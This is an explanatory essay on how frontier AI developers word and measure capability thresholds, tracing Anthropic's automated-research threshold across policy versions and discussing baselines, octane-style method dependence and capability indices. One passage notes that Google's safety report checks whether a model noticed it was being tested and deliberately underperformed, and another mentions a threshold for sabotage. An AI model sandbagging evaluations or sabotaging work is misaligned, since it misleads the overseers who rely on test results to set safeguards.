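# Reporting how close an AI model or developer is to a safety threshold when the threshold depends on how it is measured

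## What safety thresholds are and who reports on them

In AI safety, a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says its models need stronger safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish these thresholds in policy documents and periodically report how close their models are to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do this. Some thresholds concern how much a model could help people do harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Others concern what AI systems could do inside the company that built them, especially whether they could take over the work of AI research.

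Developers write most of their safety thresholds in words, so somebody has to choose a test, a rule for scoring it and something to compare the score with before anyone can report how close a model is to a threshold. Different choices can put the same model closer to the threshold or farther from it, and developers revise their choices as models and tests change. A claim such as "our model is approaching the threshold" can therefore be true under one reasonable method and false under another.

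### From a threshold to a published report

A threshold starts from a threat model, which is a specific way an AI system could contribute to a disaster. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need for that path. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, defines thresholds similarly, as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for robust new protections. A threshold is therefore a claim about what could happen in the world, which no test measures directly.

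Developers can measure how a model performs on evaluations, which are tests that stand in for the feared activity, such as answering questions about laboratory procedure, breaking into a mock computer network, or solving a research problem unaided. The measured result, such as the share of tasks completed, is the indicator. An operational definition links the indicator to the threshold by specifying a procedure and a cut-off, so that someone can check whether a model has reached the threshold.

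The indicator depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail a question when it gets one attempt and no tools, but succeed when it has a code editor and room to reason. Safety testers want the higher score because a determined attacker will not stop at one attempt. Google therefore tries to test its models with the surrounding software and computing power that later users are likely to add, but concedes that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. The exception is AI research, where Google expects nobody to try much harder than it does, so it may also look at how much its models have sped up its own work.

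Developers have fallen short of this ideal. Some of Anthropic's early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step, according to the change log for the company's policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. All twelve policies that METR compared had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but only seven dealt with elicitation.

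Outsiders learn the results from two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its abilities, the tests it underwent and the safeguards around it. Google splits this material between a model card and a safety report. For Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model of autumn 2026, the model card was 14 pages long and the safety report 217, by the count of the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) covers the threat model, the assessment against Google's thresholds and the testing by outside organisations for each area of danger. For chemical and biological weapons, it also examines whether the model noticed that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

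A risk report covers a company's models together at a given date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than their predecessors. Each report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic releases a markedly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

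### The three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that are used in high-stakes settings and could carry out sabotage, and automated research and development, which Anthropic for now assesses only for AI research. For each threshold, the policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide measures if its competitors don't. This is a real change from the first version, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level.

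OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels in each area. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

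Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and machine-learning research. When a model reaches one, Google has to write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable). An internal governance body has to accept the safety case before wider release. The framework also recommends how strongly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The April version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

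A developer can face added expense and delays when a model reaches a safety threshold, or when the developer can't rule out that it has. After OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and says many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met a stricter security standard. A false alarm wastes that money and time, while a missed crossing leaves a dangerous model behind safeguards meant for a weaker one.

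The thresholds are verbal descriptions, not scores on named tests. For example, a model reaches Google's cyber level when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means the improvement that AI assistance brings to what people can do, and somebody still has to decide how much of it is sufficient and how to measure it.

Anthropic gives a reason for leaving such things open. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It did so because fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. This is a good argument as far as accuracy goes, but outsiders can no longer look up a test and a pass mark, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes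 a good risk assessment.

### What a statement of closeness needs

To say how close a model is to a threshold, a developer needs a measured value, a line, and a scale on which the gap between them means something. Take an invented case. A test has 100 tasks, a model completes 60 of them, and the developer has said that a score of 80 would mean the model had reached the threshold. Now leave the model exactly as it is and change one thing at a time:

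- **The prompt.** Testers add an instruction to plan the work and check it before answering. The model completes eight more tasks and scores 68.
- **The scoring rule.** The original test allowed one attempt per task. If the developer allows three and counts a task as done when any attempt succeeds, the score is 72. If it demands success on all three, the score is 49.
- **The task set.** Reviewers discover that 20 tasks have faulty answer keys which reject correct solutions, and the developer deletes them. The model had failed all 20, so its 60 successes now come out of 80 tasks, and its score is 75%.
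- **The definition.** The line stood at 80 because that was the average score of human specialists who had one day for the test. The developer decides that real attackers would take a month. Specialists with a month average 90, and the line moves to 90.

A careful developer could defend each of these changes. But with the new prompt and the new definition combined, the model scores 68 against a threshold of 90. The gap has grown from 20 points to 22, even though better prompting has shown the model to be more capable than it appeared in the first test. Anyone who saw only the two gaps would think the danger had decreased slightly.

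Anthropic's records contain real examples of most of this. The missing elicitation techniques are an example involving the prompt. In 2024 the company also replaced the placeholder tasks its policy had specified for testing autonomy, because it believed the new ones gave a stronger assessment. It reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May.

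Even if the prompt and the definition stayed the same, the 20-point gap would be hard to interpret. The tasks might run from easy to very hard, so that the next 20 points require more skill than the first 60. Or the developer's last three models might have scored 20, 40 and 60 at four-month intervals, in which case the next one might reach the threshold. Whether the gap is wide depends on how much time, further training or actual danger each point represents, which can't be determined from the score alone.

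A recent proposal from OpenAI has this problem with scales. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws partly on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and lower is better. If the model gives the words that actually follow an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is ten.

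Perplexity is a continuous scale and takes little computation to measure. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity therefore can't yet be used to set a shared limit, which would need a measure that means the same thing at every company.

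### Who uses the statements

The first users are the people who decide whether to train or release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company. These people need to know whether stronger safeguards must be ready now or before the next round of tests. They can use a rough number if they know whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

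Regulators have to compare companies, so they need definitions and methods as well as conclusions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for three laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The EU law requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk" and send documentation to the regulator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same vocabulary. It is separate from the company's Preparedness Framework and has its own risk tiers, so one company can have more than one set of thresholds.

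Google also aims, voluntarily, to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It may share the design of the evaluations, their results and any checks of how robust those results are. A regulator told only that a model is below the threshold could do little with that information.

Outside reviewers need still more information to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Anthropic's policy gives them a risk report with almost nothing redacted and asks them to assess whether it contains enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is and where they disagree with it. But a full outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit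 Trust can request a review in other cases. Still, Anthropic's own conclusion about its model helps determine whether anyone outside the company must check that conclusion, which is awkward because the conclusion depends so much on the method used to reach it.

Members of the public, including journalists and independent analysts, mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes. They need to know what a score means and whether it can be compared with the previous one. Even a long report may not make this clear. thezvi welcomed Google's 217-page report but complained that many of the scores came with no way to tell what they meant. He also objected that the report compared Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

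## When the measuring method is part of the threshold

A safety threshold involves a danger, a written description of the model ability that would cause it, and a test for that ability. Any of these can change while the other two stay the same. Much of the confusion over how close a model is to a threshold comes from mistaking a change in one for a change in another.

### Danger, wording and test

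AI models could enable far more people to cause mass deaths with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2024 Anthropic set its threshold for this danger at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with only basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company proposed to compare what such people could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. But it acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison was "hard to make in practice" and said the note was meant to clarify the "conceptual threshold".

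Anthropic's tests are much narrower. In one kind of trial, it scores protocols that people write with and without a model's help, and it set the cut-off beforehand at a doubling of the score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the score by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, and Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. The cut-off is also a feature of the test, and even with perfect data nobody would think that the danger begins exactly at 2.

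Developers set thresholds on a model's capabilities mainly because these are, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, easier to evaluate than its risk. The drawback is that a capability threshold may not be clearly connected to the harm it is meant to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework on these grounds. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't explicitly connect its capability thresholds to those figures. Knowing that a model has reached a threshold therefore isn't enough to work out how much more likely such harm has become.

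A threshold is method-dependent when nobody can state its position without first choosing a measuring method, a baseline or a scoring rule. "Significantly help", like Google's "sufficient uplift", has no position until someone chooses a comparison and a cut-off. A threshold can be hard to measure without being method-dependent. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, a radar gun and a stopwatch may disagree slightly, but they estimate the same speed, and a driver doing 60 has broken the limit even if no one measures it.

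Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, work with many quantities that are defined by a measuring procedure. One is the octane number, which describes how well petrol resists knocking (igniting at the wrong moment in the engine). Laboratories burn the petrol in a standard test engine and compare it with reference fuels. They use two standard procedures, and the harsher one runs the engine faster and hotter. Ordinary European petrol has to score at least 95 on the milder test and 85 on the harsher one. American pumps show the average of the two, so petrol that scored exactly those minimums would be labelled 90 there. None of these three numbers is the one true octane number, because each depends on the procedure that defines it.

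This causes little trouble for refineries, because they all follow the same written procedures and everyone knows which procedure produced each number. So a quantity can depend on its measuring method and still be legitimate. Safety thresholds cause trouble because there is no standard test for words like "significantly help". Each developer builds its own test and rebuilds it every few months.

### Does a new test change the subject?

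Philosophers of science have argued about this for a century. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it, a view now called operationalism. Measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so Bridgman held that they involve two concepts of length, which strictly should have different names. He was thinking of Einstein, who had shown that physicists had no procedure for checking whether distant events happened at the same time, though they had talked about such events for centuries.

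If Bridgman is right, a developer that replaces its test replaces its threshold too, so it hasn't learned whether its model is nearer to the threshold or farther away. Comparing the new gap with the old one would be like subtracting an American octane number from a European one.

Realists reply that instruments can get better at measuring the same thing. Early thermometers contained air, alcohol or mercury, and they gave different readings between the fixed points of their scales. Physicists argued over which thermometer was best, which only makes sense if all of them were measuring the same quantity. Thermodynamics eventually gave them a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular liquid or gas. A realist would treat better elicitation the same way. If a new prompt lets a model solve a problem it failed last month, the realist would say that the model could already have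 solved it then and that the earlier test was wrong.

For many abilities the realist is right, because we can observe directly whether a model has done something. If a model has broken into a network, a test that missed that ability was a bad test. The realist's case is much weaker for a quantity like "the rate of AI progress". Physicists could trust that there was one temperature because their instruments' readings converged as the instruments improved, and because they had a theory that explained the remaining differences. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress. Benchmark scores, training efficiency and research output can grow at different rates, and there may be no fact about which of these is the real rate of progress. In that case it is safer to follow Bridgman's advice and give different measurements different names. A developer that uses the realist defence should be able to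 explain what it was trying to measure, without mentioning the test, and why the new test measures it better.

### Three kinds of line

The EU's AI Act contains the easiest kind of threshold to check. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this threshold as a proxy and cites an American counterpart, Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations before President Trump revoked it in 2025.

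The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give companies two ways to estimate the count. The first is based on the model's design. For a standard language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would come to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The second is based on the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the running time. If training the same model took 30 days on 20,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the result would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30%.

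The two estimates differ by 15%, but both are estimates of the same count. The regulator decides once, for everybody, what the count includes, such as the computing power used to generate artificial training data, which the Commission generally includes.

The count doesn't measure what the model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the line may match an older one above it. The law allows for this by making the line a presumption. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being over the line, and the Commission can designate a model under the line as posing such a risk.

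A test score is more closely related to the danger. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, listed tasks for testing whether a model could operate and spread without human help, and set the threshold at 50% success. Anyone with the tasks and the scoring rules could have checked the result. But in October 2024 Anthropic reduced the threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further testing, because it had decided that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require the next level of safeguards. A model could have scored 60% on a test that worked as intended without posing the danger that justified the threshold.

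The remaining kind of threshold is a description that someone judges on all the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses this kind for automated research, where the company considers the threshold met "if we determine" that certain things are true. One faulty benchmark affects this kind of judgment less, because the judges can set it aside. But the judges are then part of the measuring method, and different judges can reach different verdicts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and much other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

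In these three examples, the easier a threshold is to check, the less closely it is related to the danger. Regulators have good reason to accept a crude threshold because they must treat every company alike. A developer deciding about its own model has better information and so less excuse for using a crude threshold, but if it relies on its own judgement instead, it has to explain that judgement in a way outsiders can follow.

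### Anthropic's automated-research threshold, version by version

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research four times since October 2024. A model met the original threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, a measure of training that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

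Anthropic's acceleration branch required the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put average growth at 35× a year, so two years of growth would be 35 squared, or about 1,000×. It got the 35× by multiplying 4.2× from more computing power, 2.8× from better algorithms and 3× from improvements made after training. It called the last figure an "informal estimate", so the 1,000× threshold was no more precise than that estimate.

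Anthropic also considered a model safely below the threshold if it could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that could do them had not necessarily reached the threshold, but Anthropic would then have to test for the threshold itself.

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold in two. Automating an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, with stronger security requirements. The 1,000× figure stayed. Anthropic removed the phrase "as assessed by performance on representative tasks", which had been in the 2024 version, from the researcher threshold. The rest of the sentence hardly changed, so the threshold still described the ability but no longer included the test for it.

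The February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), went further. It set a single threshold for systems that can fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. Its "working operationalization" for AI was a model able to fit two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Anthropic kept the same years as before but dropped effective compute, and so no longer specified a unit for measuring progress. The consequences of reaching the threshold also changed. GovAI explains that Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, when the threshold is reached.

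In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) again gave two ways to meet the threshold. One was for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other was "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". For the doubling to count, it also had to be plausible that automation was responsible for much of it and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

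The comparison was now with an imagined present in which AI systems contribute little to research, instead of with 2018–2024. Anthropic now also made clear that doubling its researchers' productivity was not enough, because "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". If a shortage of chips is delaying experiments, researchers who work twice as fast will spend most of the time they save waiting.

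Version 3.4, from July 2026, added another comparison. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also twice "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without such help, where extended means at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could". People had asked whether a constant or slowing rate of progress could count if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, and Anthropic said it could not. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

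Another rewording may follow. Anthropic was considering an update to the policy in the autumn of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. On 10 November, the company declared the threshold met. In a stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic explained that its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

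Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The wording supports him. In February it was about what "a model" could do, but since April the acceleration branch has been about the pace of progress, which Anthropic may "observe or expect". A company can expect that pace to double next year without having a model today that could double it.

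### The wordings in two invented worlds

In the first world, AI assistants have made every researcher twice as productive, but chips are scarce and capabilities improve only 30% faster than they did in 2018–2024. In the second, capabilities improve at the 2018–2024 pace, but research has become harder, and without AI's help they would improve half as fast. In both worlds, no model can replace a human researcher outright, and nobody expects the pace to change. The table shows whether each world meets the acceleration part of each wording.

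| Wording | Researchers twice as productive, progress 30% faster | Progress steady, but half as fast without AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 and March 2025 | No | No |
| February 2026 | No | No |
| April 2026 | No | Yes, if the trend could still lead to acceleration |
| July 2026 | No | No |

One of the answers for the first world is less certain than it seems. In February 2026, the general description covered systems that "dramatically accelerate" the work of research teams, and doubling everyone's productivity might well qualify. Only the working operationalization clearly rules this out. Two assessors relying on different sentences of the same policy could have disagreed until Anthropic settled the matter in April.

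In the second world, an assessor could have reported in June 2026 that the threshold had been crossed and in August that it had not, even though nothing about the models or the research had changed.

Anthropic defends the July answer by arguing that the steady trend might continue, as long as other factors keep slowing progress by as much as AI speeds it up. I find this argument hard to fault if the danger is runaway acceleration.

 

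But a company in the second world also depends on its AI systems for half its progress and would lose a great deal by switching them off. Anthropic's separate threshold for systems that could carry out sabotage covers part of this problem. The slowdown might also end. If a chip shortage had caused it and the shortage eased, progress could speed up quickly, and the July wording would give early warning only if Anthropic saw the change coming.

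The dispute between Bridgman and the realists applies here too. Anthropic defends the July change as a realist would, saying that the threshold was always meant to capture recursive self-improvement and that the new wording describes it better. This defense is convincing for July but less so for April, when the threshold changed from tracking how fast AI was improving to tracking how much of that speed was due to AI. These are different quantities, so a better way of measuring one is not a way of measuring the other. The July wording requires both to be high.

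### How far the companies differ

Other developers' thresholds differ from Anthropic's at least as much as Anthropic's own versions differ from one another. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tried to derive a minimum threshold for every company and a shared way of measuring it. They worry that a company can adopt a weaker or vaguer threshold than its competitors while claiming much the same commitments, which pressures the others to follow.

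Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It used to list the ability as one that needed investigation, but dropped the category in February 2026. Google's threshold depends on outcomes, and a model reaches it if it adds expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI specifies no baseline for comparison. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold, for example if it automates such attacks but defenders use it to fix their systems just as quickly.

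Anterola and colleagues put the two on one scale by converting them into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage from each success. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI, and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. The method is sensible, but its result depends heavily on the starting figure. One estimate of the global cost of cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If a model raises cybercrime by 1% and the threshold is an extra $1 billion a year, the model is well over the threshold using the global estimate ($5 billion added) but well under it using the FBI's figure ($166 million added). Anterola and colleagues prefer the global estimate because reported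 losses leave so much out, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative.

For biological weapons, the three companies' wording already agrees fairly well at the lower level, where the concern is help for people without specialist skills. The difficulty is in testing, because Anterola and colleagues could find no test that leaves models room to score higher, that more than one company accepts, and that covers the whole path from idea to attack. There is also no record of sophisticated modern attacks to check a risk model against. They therefore decline to propose a number, which seems right, because shared wording is worth little when each company would check it differently.

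For automated research, Anterola and colleagues do propose a threshold, which a model reaches by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. It comes from OpenAI's Critical level, which a model reaches by delivering a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that this can match Anthropic's doubling if "several" means three. Five times the normal pace for three months yields 15 months of progress, and twice the normal pace for a year yields 24 months. Both are 12 months more than usual.

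The match is fragile. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's level requires 24 extra months of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. A company that progressed at three times the normal pace for a year would also gain 24 extra months, but it would not reach the proposed floor of five times the normal pace. Google's wording fits the floor only because Google doesn't define "substantially accelerating" progress, so it would fit almost any other number too.

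## Faster than what: choosing the baseline

Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up are both ratios of the current pace of progress to a baseline pace. A slower baseline makes current progress look faster. Anthropic's policy gives no figure for either of its two baselines, so readers can't tell from it what pace would count as double.

### Why doubling 9× gives 81×

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline pace. In its example, computing power grows 3× a year and algorithms become 3× more efficient, for a combined 9× "effective scaleup". Two years at that pace would give 9 × 9 = 81×, which a company moving at double the rate would achieve in one year.

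Because this kind of progress compounds, twice as fast as 9× growth is 81× growth over the same period. Growing 9× takes about 3.2 doublings, and growing 81× takes about 6.3, twice as many. Growing 18× takes only 4.2, which is about a third faster than 9×.

Squaring also magnifies any mistake in the baseline. If computing power had really grown 4× a year rather than 3×, the baseline would be 12× and double the rate would be 144×. That one-third increase in the growth of computing power would raise the threshold by 78%.

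The example also implies that research would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. AI systems that write code and run experiments mostly improve algorithms. If computing power kept growing 3× a year, algorithms would have to supply the other 27×, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress rather than half (*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*). On that split, algorithmic progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast.

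### Putting every model on one scale

To track its pace, Anthropic uses a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and scores at either end barely distinguish one model from another.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and puts both on the same scale:

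expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 73%, a model at 160 should score 88%, and a model at 180 should score 98%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

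The formula doesn't fix the index's zero or the size of a point. If you add ten to every ability and every difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same, so whoever compiles the index has to set the scale by reference to particular models. This makes a score of 160 meaningless on its own. But the ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on how the scale is set, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor. That is a good reason to report how much faster the index is rising instead of its level.

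A steady rise also has a definite meaning, because each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. In the invented benchmark, ten points multiply the odds by 2.7, whether the model starts with a success rate of 50% or 90%.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combined 37 benchmarks in spring 2026. Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Anthropic says the AECI drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Epoch's data and Anthropic's have few models and benchmarks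 in common, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch's.

Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the highest scores in Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding and multi-step skills would let AI speed up AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which left few that could measure the score precisely.

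Outsiders can't easily check the result. Anthropic published the first scores only as a chart, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values extracted from it. Todd reports an outside estimate that Mythos Preview was on trend by Epoch's index, but that estimate came from rescaling Anthropic's own numbers, so it isn't an independent check. Someone also told Todd that Anthropic had pinned its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making its scores too high. An error like that can distort a comparison with Epoch's index, but it doesn't change the slope ratio.

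### How long did the jump take?

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a system card for a smaller model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of the eight models that had each set a new company record, up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

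Those 5.8 points are a distance. To get a pace, we also need to know how long the extra gain took. The table below illustrates this using Anthropic's line and three assumed periods.

| Period over which the extra 5.8 points arose | Gain expected on the old line | Actual gain | Pace compared with the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6× |
| 5 months | 5.7 points | 11.5 points | 2.0× |
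| 12 months | 13.6 points | 19.4 points | 1.4× |

The same model, at the same distance above the same line, can therefore be far past a doubling, exactly at it, or well short of it. Two months is roughly the gap between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and five months is roughly the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. But release dates are a poor guide to when the work happened, because researchers may have spent a year on an idea that first appeared in Mythos Preview, and a developer can hold back a finished model for weeks.

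Anthropic's own calculation also depended on where the baseline ended. It took only the best-scoring configuration of each record-setting model, drew one line through the earlier models and another through the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, where the two lines meet, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the index's growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line then covers little more than a single jump.

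The baseline also changed, from about 15.6 points a year in the Mythos Preview card to 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card, partly because Anthropic refits the whole index for each edition. Double the baseline rate is therefore about 31 points a year using the earlier figure and about 27 using the later one.

Anthropic also checked whether its method raises false alarms by refitting the index as of each past release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a sensible precaution because there is no later data to correct the newest point on a chart. In its other checks, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models. The upward bend remained, but Anthropic concluded that its size varied significantly with the data and the method.

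Mythos Preview could have been a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace. If it was a one-off jump, Anthropic's best model a year later would still be 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the pace had permanently doubled, that model would be 19.4 points above it. Anthropic couldn't tell from one model which had happened, so it had to wait for its successors.

The released successors did not settle the question. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the model a score of 162.1, with a 95% range from 158.0 to 167.3. Claude Mythos 5, from June, scored 161.3. Opus 5 was the first model of its class to score above the old line, but Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope. It also left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio because it did not consider the model an advance of the frontier, even though its central estimate was the highest so far.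 The rule is defensible because the two scores are statistically indistinguishable, but it is another choice that affects the answer.

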